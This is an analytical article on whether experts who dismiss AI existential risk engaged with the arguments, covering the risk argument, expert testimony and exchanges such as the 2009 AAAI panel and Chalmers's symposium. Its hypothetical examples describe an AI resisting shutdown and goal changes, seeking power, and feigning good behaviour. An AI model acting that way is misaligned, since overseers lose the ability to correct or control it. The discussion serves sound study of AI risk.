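# Expert Dismissal of Long-Term AI Risk, and Whether the Arguments Were Engaged

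## The two claims and the argument they concern

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some AI researchers, philosophers and people in related fields think the risk is serious enough to work on now, while others think it is remote, a confused idea or a distraction. Here, "concerned" describes people who think the risk is high and "sceptic" describes people who think it is low. Neither term is meant as praise or criticism.

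People who disagree about long-term AI risk also disagree about expert opinion on it. Critics of those who are concerned say that experts regard the warnings as futurist speculation that merits no serious reply. They can cite a 2009 panel of AI researchers, quoted in Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), that was sceptical about "radical views expressed by futurists". Defenders reply that the experts who dismissed the warnings had mostly not engaged with the arguments. Both claims could be true, although they seem to conflict, and the critics' claim combines two separate statements.

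### Three statements

One claim is that experts dismiss AI existential risk. This is a claim about what experts think, so anyone can check it by asking them. Journalists often make it. In 2015 Scott Alexander collected several examples in his Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, including a *Popular Science* article whose writer assured readers that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them".

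A different claim is that the experts' dismissal gives everybody else a good reason to ignore the subject. People seldom say this outright, but they tend to imply it in a headline (*Popular Science*'s was that Bill Gates fears AI but researchers "know better") or in a joke. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, answered that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking "your AC guy about climate change", as reported in Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. The joke works only if better-qualified people exist and the public ought to listen to them instead.

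People who defend those worried about long-term AI risk usually make the other claim, that experts dismissed the arguments without engaging with them. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that he saw less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject understood the technical work on it. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, labels one category of sceptic "Ignorant of Literature", meaning commentators who seem not to know the main books or the reasoning in them.

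None of these statements implies another. Experts might dismiss the risk after long study, or dismiss it without reading the arguments and happen to be right. If a defender shows that the dismissal was careless, that weakens the case for deferring to it but does not show whether the risk is real. A critic who shows that most experts are unworried still has to explain why their view should carry weight on this question.

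### The argument for risk

Judging whether an expert engaged with an argument requires knowing what the argument is. Proponents have published several versions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives one in five steps, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one in six premises. The shared core is roughly as follows.

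1. People can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.
2. AI may then surpass us. At the far end lies superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. One route there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability that comes about because AI systems design better AI systems.
3. The goals of such a system may not be the intended ones. The difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend is the alignment problem.
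4. Agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. This thesis, instrumental convergence, makes a powerful system with the wrong goals dangerous even if harm to people is no part of those goals.
5. Attempts at correction may fail, because the system has reason to resist them and may be better at planning and persuasion than the people who make them.

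If all five hold, people could permanently lose control of their future, or die out.

Stories make the step about goals easier to see. Swoboda and colleagues use King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and then could not eat. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, which Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* retells, an advanced AI told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth into paper-clip factories, without malice. A machine that is switched off makes no paper clips, so a machine that plans well enough will avoid being switched off, even though nobody told it to value its own survival. It will also avoid having its goals rewritten, because it would make fewer paper clips with new ones.

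The philosopher David Chalmers has given the most careful statement of the argument that human-level AI would lead to something far beyond it. *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentators, splits the argument into three premises: there will be human-level AI; if so, there will be greater-than-human AI; and if so, there will be AI as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", which covers catastrophes, resource shortages and a decision not to build the next system. Chalmers numbered the premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

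Carlsmith had a similar purpose, but his argument needs fewer assumptions and relies little on a sudden explosion of ability. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and model with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would achieve. He argues that by 2070 such systems will be feasible, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. He also argues that some of the unsafe ones will seek power in ways that do great damage (he suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth), that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

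Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × … × P(6 | 1–5)

In 2021 he put the result at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Because the probabilities are multiplied, a sceptic has to cast strong doubt on only one premise. A reader who gives all six premises 80 per cent ends at about 26 per cent, but one who gives five of them 80 per cent and the sixth 5 per cent ends below 2 per cent. A question about a premise is a crux if its answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute.

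Some steps in the argument can be assessed with evidence as well as reasoning. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises as narrower claims. For instance, it replaces a general awareness of power with the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in real use, which experimenters can look for.

People often confuse this argument with a separate one, that someone might use AI to make weapons or have an accident with it. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as a different pathway with different assumptions, since it needs neither AGI nor a system with goals of its own. A critic who shows that terrorists with a chatbot could not kill everyone has answered the argument from misuse but not the one from misaligned goals.

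### What counts as engagement

From here on, engaging with an argument means identifying it, stating it in a form its proponents accept, giving a reason against a premise or a step, and answering the replies. This is a strict, stipulated standard. Many sensible people who think the risk is small would not meet it, and failing to meet it does not make them wrong.

Two invented replies illustrate the test. "This is science fiction" fails, because a scenario's resemblance to a film has no bearing on whether any of the five steps is true. "The system will have no goals of its own, because its designers decide what it works towards" meets the third part of the test, since it gives a reason against the step about goals, but it may not meet the rest. A proponent will answer that the paper-clip machine also works towards what its designers decided, and that this is how the problem arises. Alexander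 made this complaint on Slate Star Codex about a real expert, whom the press had quoted as saying that smart computers "won't create their own goals". To engage fully, the critic would have to answer that objection, perhaps with a reason to think that designers can state a goal well enough.

A technical objection can also address an argument that the proponent did not make. According to Chalmers, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever-smaller improvements can have a limited total, since gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20. This is mathematically correct, but the argument stipulates that each generation improves on the last by at least some fixed amount, which rules out such a series. One can still doubt that every generation will improve by that much, as McDermott went on to do.

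The requirement that critics state the argument in a form its proponents accept is harder to meet than it looks, because proponents do not all accept the same version. Carlsmith lists writers who think the case for concern has changed over the years, though he sees a constant core. A critic who refuted the version in circulation at the time did engage with the argument, even if proponents now prefer a different one.

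Defenders should likewise treat sceptics' arguments fairly, and have not always done so. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort sceptical views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that the views are mistaken. Swoboda and colleagues do better, setting out three popular sceptical arguments as premises and conclusions before assessing them. Even so, they say they are reconstructing a line of thought and care less about interpreting the sceptics' texts accurately, so it is unclear whether the sceptics would recognise the result.

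### Ignoring, ridicule, rebuttal and reasoned refusal

Strictly speaking, to dismiss a claim is to reject it as not worth examining, with or without giving a reason. In ordinary use, the word has a much broader meaning.

Some experts ignore the argument, and it is hard to tell whether they hold it in contempt, lack the time to respond or have never encountered it. Others may only seem silent because of where one looks. Swoboda and colleagues observe that sceptics air their objections in interviews, opinion pieces and posts, while hardly any scholarly publications develop the sceptical case systematically. Someone who searched only the journals would wrongly conclude that these sceptics had not responded.

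Others ridicule it. In the report that Gulf News carried, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council on risk at OpenAI, called the arguments "sci-fi" and said they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". Yampolskiy has gathered dozens of such labels, from "luddite" to "nerd Apocalypse". But people who ridicule the argument may still have reasons. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of a BBC report, reports that people from large AI companies responded to the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", and also argued that the scenarios are very hypothetical and lack concrete evidence. Guerrero-Saade, too, said that the arguments do not hold water. The report does not identify which premise he rejects, but he may well have told the reporter, since newspapers cut material from interviews.

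A rebuttal gives a reason against a step in an argument. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, offers one in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He is responding to the suggestion that an AI system might wipe people out with an engineered virus. He points out that designing a pathogen is far from making one, because temperature, sequence and order of assembly all have to be right, and one misplaced part ruins the whole. This rebuttal engages with one route to extinction, but it does not address the versions of the argument that end in humanity's permanent loss of power, which don't require a virus.

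The last kind, reasoned refusal, means declining to debate a claim and giving an argument for declining. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable so that they do not turn into religious ones. The science writer Philip Ball objects to the framing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he treats the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the AI industry has imposed. Neither Khlaaf nor Ball says which of the five steps is false, so neither objection passes the third part of the test as a reply to the argument for risk. But each objection is an argument, and defenders cannot answer it by repeating the five steps. To answer Khlaaf, they would have to show which of their claims an observation could refute.

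Some experts respond in more than one of these ways. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" that rest on untestable assumptions, which is a reasoned refusal. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) also describes a study in which he and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as means of extinction. They found that each would require human action and face large obstacles, but accepted that they could not rule extinction out. Quoting only the word "prophecies" would wrongly suggest that he had not examined the question.

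### Which experts

"Experts" may mean machine-learning researchers, who build and study the systems, or safety researchers, who work on keeping them under control. It may also mean forecasters, including superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Philosophers and social scientists could also count as experts. The argument draws on the expertise of all these groups at different points. Machine-learning researchers know most about whether present methods could lead to AGI, but whether having a goal implies seeking power is partly a question for philosophers, and whether companies would rush out a system they only half understand is a question about firms and governments.

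Whether experts dismiss the risk can depend on which group is asked. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, and his colleague Samuel Marks says that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Khlaaf, who has also worked on safety at a leading laboratory, rejects such claims as unscientific, so even knowing that someone is a safety researcher is not enough to predict their view.

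Each side has grounds for discounting the other's experts. Yampolskiy holds that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts", much as a specialist in cement is no authority on where to put the emergency exits, and that many have careers that depend on AI development going ahead unhindered. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, draws the opposite conclusion, that working in the industry makes people less reliable when they predict catastrophe. In the comments under his post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander remarked that anyone who rejects AI researchers as biased and everybody else as ignorant has ruled out trusting anyone. A reader objected that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically correct, but it leaves the public with no expert verdict to defer to, which defeats both the critics' case for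 deference and the defenders' appeal to distinguished allies.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), who is sceptical about extinction by 2030, accepts that Coxon's roughly three years at OpenAI and Anthropic put him in a position to report what people there think, but considers other things he said speculative or outside his expertise. By the same standard, Xing's training in microbiology is relevant to whether a machine could get a pathogen made, but hardly relevant to whether it would have goals that called for one.

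## What an expert's dismissal can and cannot show

Most people cannot check the argument for AI risk themselves, so they ask what experts think, as they do with bridges and medicines. As the philosopher Mizrahi points out, an expert's judgement counts as evidence only if experts are significantly more likely than novices to be right. The same expert can meet this condition on one question but not on another.

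### When deferring makes sense

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He suggests looking at each expert's arguments, how many other experts agree, and each expert's credentials, interests and biases, and track record. Goldman's account and later work on expertise suggest four conditions for an expert who dismisses a claim.

For a dismissal to count as evidence, the expert needs competence in the relevant field. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) defines experts as people with enough evidence to answer their field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Linus Pauling met both conditions in chemistry, where he won a Nobel Prize, but not in medicine, where he claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

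The expert also needs to know the argument. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, such as whether a drug works, from secondary questions about what evidence and arguments exist and what leading researchers think of them. An expert in the full sense knows a lot about both.

Agreement among several experts is stronger evidence than one expert's opinion only if they reached their views at least partly independently. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion, however many of them there are.

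Finally, the expert needs a track record, or at least a line of work in which mistakes get corrected. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who usually considered only one plan and did well with it because they had seen so many fires. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out, but feedback from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Kahneman and Klein concluded that expert intuition is worth trusting where events are predictable and the expert has had a chance to learn their patterns. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is reliable. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise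 in Decision Making*, add that the feedback has to be immediate and accurate.

Laypeople can sometimes check an expert's track record without becoming experts themselves. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Laypeople cannot predict it, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right.

### AI researchers on two questions

AI researchers meet these conditions well on questions about how current systems work. They build the systems, know the debates about them, and find out fairly quickly whether an idea works. Other groups repeat their experiments, so agreement among researchers is some evidence that they are right.

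What much later systems would do is a different question. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. Why the dinosaurs died out is one example, since the answer draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Timelines* (2021) that even the narrower question of when transformative AI will arrive draws on AI, neuroscience, animal behaviour, economics, philosophy and history, and that no field of experts studies it. He compared relying only on AI researchers for such forecasts to relying on oil or solar companies to forecast climate change. In both cases, he argued, the builders have part of the picture, but forecasting is a different activity from building.

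Yampolskiy calls AI researchers the wrong experts because they typically specialise in a subfield, such as computer vision or knowledge representation, which does not make them experts in safety. He is right, but lacking expertise in safety does not disqualify them from judging other steps of the argument, least of all whether people can build AGI.

It is also unclear how far knowledge of today's systems carries over to later ones. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which boys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. After the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it. He remarks that they would have had no such advantage in a liquid with different properties. Similarly, a researcher's knowledge will carry over if later systems share the deep structure of present ones. If sceptics are right that current methods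 will never lead to AGI, any AGI will be a different kind of system, and their knowledge of current systems will be less useful for predicting how it would behave.

The other conditions are also harder to meet. A researcher can have a distinguished career without reading the case for AI risk, because the work does not require it. The independence of experts' opinions is doubtful too, since people in one field often take their views from the same few sources, and on this question they have few experiments of their own that could lead them to different conclusions.

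Neither side has much of a track record. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would gain abilities such as folding laundry and writing high-school essays. Anyone can eventually check such forecasts, but an expert who predicts well when AI will gain an ability may not be good at judging what a system would do with it. On the concerned side, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a LessWrong forum discussion, cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 median estimate of 2050 for transformative AI and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 bet, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Nobody can build a good record of predicting human extinction, because no one would be alive to confirm a correct prediction.

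Ballantyne advises experts who stray outside their field to learn the other field or become less confident. This applies equally to philosophers making claims about neural networks and machine-learning researchers making claims about the goals of future agents. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* the blogger Noah Smith objects by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The objection matters here because safety researchers regard AI risk as their field, while some sceptics deny that it is a field. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, defend trespassing more often than most philosophers do, but only by people who know whom to defer to and take the existing debate very seriously. A machine-learning researcher who rejects the case for risk could meet that standard only if they had read it.

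### The comparison with science denial

Yampolskiy also compares scepticism about AI risk with science denial. He adapts a definition from discussions of climate change, calling someone a denier if they reject the scientific consensus on AI risk or doubt it without good reason. He argues that denial of climate change delayed government action, and that denial of AI risk could be harder to recover from because AI might advance much faster than the climate warms. He uses the milder word "skepticism" for doubts about superintelligence, since the evidence for it is weaker and nobody can test systems that do not yet exist.

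The comparison holds only if there is a consensus for the sceptics to deny. Yampolskiy says there is a broad one "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it", and cites open letters with thousands of signatures. But one of those letters is about autonomous weapons, and a person can sign a call for safe and beneficial AI without accepting the five steps of the argument for risk. Many people join the safety community because they already think the risk is serious, so agreement within it is weak evidence too.

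He also treats expert opinion inconsistently. He answers the objection that most AI researchers are not worried by saying that it misrepresents their views and is irrelevant anyway, since 2 + 2 = 5 would be wrong even if every mathematician believed it. By that reasoning, a consensus among safety researchers would also be irrelevant, and contradicting it would not be unscientific. Elsewhere he writes that a sharp mind would find it difficult to study the best literature on AI risk and stay unconvinced. Anyone who believes this will be tempted to treat continued doubt as a sign that the critic has not studied enough, and by that standard no critic can count as informed.

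### How much one dismissal is worth

Suppose an outsider hears an expert dismiss the argument but does not know whether the expert has studied it. A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much the outsider learns. An informed expert dismisses a flawed argument with probability 0.9 and a sound one with probability 0.3. An uninformed expert dismisses either with probability 0.8, because the conclusion sounds absurd. Suppose also that 21 per cent of experts are informed. That figure comes from a survey of AI experts that measured familiarity, and using it here assumes that familiar experts are informed.

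| Who dismisses the argument | Probability if it is flawed | Probability if it is sound | Evidence for "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An informed expert | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 to 1 |
| An uninformed expert | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 to 1 (none) |
| An expert chosen at random | 0.821 | 0.695 | about 1.18 to 1 |

The last row is a weighted average of the other two:

0.21 × 0.9 + 0.79 × 0.8 = 0.821

0.21 × 0.3 + 0.79 × 0.8 = 0.695

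An outsider who started at even odds would now think it 54 per cent likely that the argument is flawed. If the outsider had known that the expert was informed, the figure would be 75 per cent.

Several dismissals are stronger evidence than one if the experts are independent. The outsider can then multiply the ratios, so ten dismissals give (0.821 / 0.695)¹⁰, or about 5.3 to 1, which is stronger evidence than one informed expert provides.

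Goldman shows why shared opinion spoils this. For two experts, X and Y, who both dismiss the argument, the combined evidence is

P(X | flawed) / P(X | sound) × P(Y | X, flawed) / P(Y | X, sound)

The second fraction measures how much more likely Y is to join X in dismissing the argument if it is flawed than if it is sound. If Y is equally likely to join X either way, the fraction is 1 and Y's dismissal adds no evidence. This is true even if Y joins X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the argument is flawed. If nine of the ten experts took their opinion from the first in this way, the ten dismissals together still have a likelihood ratio of only 1.18 to 1.

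Experts can discuss a question and still form partly independent opinions. One expert might listen to another's reasons, think of objections the other had missed, and agree only after answering them. Someone who has merely heard colleagues laugh about killer robots has not tested the reasons in this way.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One exception is when Y chooses carefully whom to follow, because Y's choice of X is then some evidence that X is reliable. A researcher might similarly trust her field's view of AI risk because the field has been right about so much else, but most of what she has seen it get right concerns existing systems.

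The result also depends heavily on the assumption that uninformed experts cannot tell a flawed argument from a sound one. Critics might say that years of technical work help people recognise bad arguments, even ones they have not studied. If uninformed experts dismissed sound arguments with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, one dismissal would count against an argument by about 1.5 to 1, and ten independent ones by about 70 to 1. So defenders need to show that most sceptics have not read the literature, and also give a reason to think that a sceptic's first impression is unreliable on this subject.

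### Reasons for refusing to engage

Some experts decline to debate AI risk for political or social reasons, for example because they think the debate distracts from present harms. Others have reasons about what it is sensible to believe, and these deserve a proper answer.

No physicist has time to read every amateur's refutation of Einstein. Ballantyne thinks he is justified in dismissing astrology, even though astrologers have evidence and skills that he lacks, because he has good reason to think their methods unreliable. A researcher might dismiss the case for AI risk on the same grounds after a glance, but Ballantyne warns that it is much easier to call another field worthless than to recognise reliably that it is. Many philosophers have told him that a famous problem in his own specialism was a complete waste of time. A lack of time also does not support a verdict on the argument, so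 researchers who have not examined it can stay silent or say that they have not looked at it.

Goldman suggests that a layperson who cannot follow the technical details of a debate may still notice that one expert answers every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. He takes this as modest evidence of greater expertise, though a polished debater can fake it. If the sceptical experts do not take part, the public cannot make this comparison, and defenders of the AI risk arguments cannot claim to have won it.

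Another reason for refusing is the poor record of long chains of argument about the future. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, as saying that doomsday scenarios involve a long series of if-thens, and that a failure at any point would prevent the apocalypse. A sceptic can add that many plausible chains of reasoning have failed at a step nobody was worried about, so it can be reasonable to expect a fault without being able to name it. A chain may also be longer than it looks, because people who have discussed it for years stop noticing some of their assumptions.

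This is a good reason to lower one's estimate, but it does not establish by how much. The number of steps depends partly on presentation, since anyone can split a claim into ten smaller ones. If several routes lead to disaster, a failed step in one does not block the others. The prediction that all will go well also depends on several steps, such as developers noticing dangerous systems in time and competition not pushing them into using those systems anyway.

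Sceptics can also cite the many failed predictions of the end of the world. These show that people predict it too readily, which is a reason to start with a low probability, but they don't help distinguish a good warning from a bad one. A correct forecast of extinction could never appear in the record, because nobody would survive to add it. Yampolskiy reproduces a list, compiled by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of remarks AI researchers may come to regret. One is that machines have never killed millions of people, so by induction they never will. Before 1945, similar reasoning would have led to the conclusion that no single bomb could destroy a city.

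In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and threatens some fantastically large harm if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a harm large enough to outweigh your doubts. Under a rule that multiplies probabilities by stakes, you should hand over the wallet, and most people conclude that something is wrong with applying the rule this way. Yampolskiy invites the comparison when he writes that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence, multiplied by the "infinite value of the Universe", counts against scepticism. With infinite stakes, the same reasoning would support taking precautions against any imaginable catastrophe, including contradictory ones.

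Many people who are concerned about AI risk do not argue this way, though. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 per cent is far above the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. A sceptic may answer that the estimate comes from the doubtful chain of argument. If so, the dispute is about whether the estimate is too high, and settling that means examining the premises.

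Khlaaf's charge of unfalsifiability is most serious when every observation seems to fit the theory, for example when an AI system's bad behaviour is taken to confirm the danger and its good behaviour is dismissed because it may be pretending. Proponents can reply that experiments could count against several of their premises, even though nobody would survive a test that confirmed the conclusion. They should tell critics which findings would lower their estimates of the risk. Sceptics who are confident that advanced AI will be safe should also say what would make them less confident, because nobody can yet test that prediction either.

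Karnofsky describes a more general reason for holding back. The claims sound wild, only a small group of similar people discusses them, and the subject resembles a story that clever people tell themselves about their own importance, so it might seem better to wait until a mature field with hundreds or thousands of experts has reached a consensus. He accepts these worries but argues against waiting, since the technology may arrive before the field does. He adds that if the best critics find the subject too silly to discuss, taking it more seriously is the most likely way to get them to respond. It is also hard to see how any idea, including a true one, could gain acceptance if everyone ignored ideas that lacked a consensus.

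Karnofsky's organisation had also asked outside experts to review its technical reports. An independent check, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports behind his forecasts. The reviews concern when powerful AI might arrive, not whether it would kill anyone. Karnofsky's replies are good reasons to investigate the subject, but they do not show that the risk is high. He says the lack of consensus is a reason to look hard for flaws before accepting his claims.

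### Who studies the arguments

The complaint that sceptics have not studied the arguments can also work against the people who make it. Few people spend years on the literature about AI risk unless they already found the idea plausible. The best-informed group may therefore be mostly believers whether or not the argument is sound, just as the people who know most about astrology are mostly astrologers. Goldman allows that someone who knows all the evidence and opinions in a field is an expert in a weak sense, even if their own answers to its main questions are largely wrong.

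In the table's invented numbers, an informed expert fails to dismiss a sound argument with probability 0.7 and a flawed one with probability 0.1, so an informed expert who takes the argument seriously is 7 to 1 evidence that it is sound. But if the informed are mostly people who liked the argument from the start, and they would fail to dismiss a flawed one with probability 0.6, the evidence drops to 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.2 to 1. That is roughly as weak as the evidence from a randomly chosen expert's dismissal.

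Money can bias a whole group as well. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. He also warns that a research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and that outsiders will struggle to notice. AI companies have an interest in playing down the danger of their products, but organisations that work to reduce AI risk would lose their funding if donors decided there was no such risk.

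Showing that a critic never read an argument does not support the argument. It moves the critic into the table's second row, where a dismissal is not evidence either way. The odds return to what they were before the critic spoke, and the defender still has to make the case. Better evidence would come from people who started with no view, or an unfavourable one, and studied the arguments because somebody asked them to.

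## Published exchanges between critics and defenders, 2009 to 2022

Several well-known critics of the argument for AI risk made their case in print, and defenders published replies. These exchanges show how far the critics engaged with the argument and how well the defenders had stated it.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel of 25 leading researchers to consider where their work might lead in the long run. After months of email and phone calls, most of them met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), report that panellists reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. The panel was sceptical about such an explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over AI systems. One of its groups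 suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes".

Unlike many critics, the panellists had therefore looked at the idea before rejecting it. But the chairs give no argument for the scepticism. They suggest that researchers share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" with outsiders, yet they don't state that rationale. The closest they come to an argument is a remark that AI researchers openly call progress in their field somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to expect AGI late, but it is not evidence about what AGI would do.

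Some panellists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, and the chairs expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. It was therefore early to plan a public campaign about its low likelihood, though a person can reasonably think something unlikely before defining it exactly.

The chairs called their report interim and wrote that the final report had "not yet been issued". The final report seems never to have appeared. In 2026, AAAI still maintains a page about the panel, which links to the chairs' report, slides from a briefing and a newspaper article, but not to any later report.

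The summary also hides some disagreement. The interim report gives no hint of the views of David McAllester, who chaired the group on pace and control. Scott Alexander later listed him among concerned researchers on Slate Star Codex, citing a newspaper article in which McAllester called machines that design smarter versions of themselves an "incredibly dangerous scenario". McAllester also wrote on his blog that most academic computer scientists dismiss any talk of real success in AI, and that it seemed prudent to think about friendly AI because nobody could predict when human-level AI would come.

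About five years after the panel, its co-chair, Selman, recalled in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them "too alarmist". He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. Researchers had not predicted this, and many had given up on the neural networks that made it possible. If Selman is right, technical progress changed researchers' minds more than any argument did, which suggests that much of the earlier comfort had rested on the belief that AGI was far away.

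### Chalmers and his commentators

Few academics in other fields had taken up the subject either. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 article on the intelligence explosion had gone largely unappreciated. Most later discussion had been on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Chalmers thought the idea's speculative flavour might have put academics off, and called their resistance a shame.

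Chalmers's article drew 26 commentaries in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In his reply, he counts about seven as wholly sceptical and three as mildly sceptical. He judges that three of the seven engaged with his arguments in detail, while the other four expressed scepticism "without really engaging these arguments". All three mild sceptics engaged at least a little, so by his count six of the ten sceptical commentaries dealt with the argument to some degree. That share is higher than defenders' complaints would suggest, although people who agree to comment on an article are more likely than most experts to have read it.

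Chalmers was judging his own critics, and he may have been too harsh on some of them. He lists the AI researcher Igor Aleksander among those who did not engage with his argument. But Aleksander disputed one of its premises when he argued that nobody could design a system of greater than human intelligence without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers himself answers this as an objection to the premise, replying that engineers might copy a brain without understanding it, or reach intelligence by a quite different route through machine learning.

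The economist Robin Hanson engaged with the argument, accepting that machines would become far more intelligent than people but finding the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because existing trends would lead there anyway. He cited IQ scores, which had risen by about three points a decade, and the ways culture and the economy were adding to what people could do together. Chalmers answered that three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. He added that Hanson gave no argument for expecting much faster growth. This criticism is not quite fair, since Hanson had pointed out that growth sped up enormously with farming and again with industry.

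Hanson also compared conflict between people and machines to conflict between generations, which societies manage with contracts and savings. Chalmers replied that people might have little to offer far more powerful machines, and that the machines might have little reason to respect human law, depending on their values. This exchange addressed danger more directly than most of the symposium, which was largely about whether superintelligence would come.

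The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012) that Chalmers's reasoning "proves both too much and too little". If superintelligence is likely, Prinz argued, it has probably happened already, and we are probably simulated beings whose creators will destroy us before we can threaten them. Such a catastrophe is one of the "defeaters" that Chalmers had allowed for in his premises. Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations without watching them, and would have little to fear from those. Prinz's scenario is stranger than the one he was criticising, but he addressed the argument as Chalmers had stated it, and Chalmers answered his objection.

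Even the critics who engaged mostly passed over the point that Chalmers considered decisive. He calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If D(x) is the intelligence of the best system that a designer of intelligence x can build, the thesis can be written as

D(x + δ) ≥ D(x) + δ

Suppose the first AI system can design a successor 10 units more intelligent than itself. The thesis implies that the successor, and every later system, can also improve on itself by at least 10 units, so there is no upper limit. But if each gain is smaller than the one before, as in McDermott's series, the total can have a limit. The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on how large each gain is relative to the previous one. Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators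 had focused on this.

At one of Chalmers's talks, a teacher in the audience objected to the intelligence explosion thesis in a few sentences. By the same reasoning, if people could train a "superteacher" who taught better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects one, since a teacher who is 10 per cent better than another does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. Chalmers took the parallel seriously, though he thought AI design might differ from teaching in this respect. The parallel shows that the thesis needs evidence, but does not refute it.

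### Critics close to the Singularity Institute

Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who knew the Singularity Institute well. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, had held the title of director of research there and was still an adviser. After he wrote about his project online, people influenced by the Institute told him he might kill everyone. One said that going ahead without being certain of safety was like committing the Holocaust.

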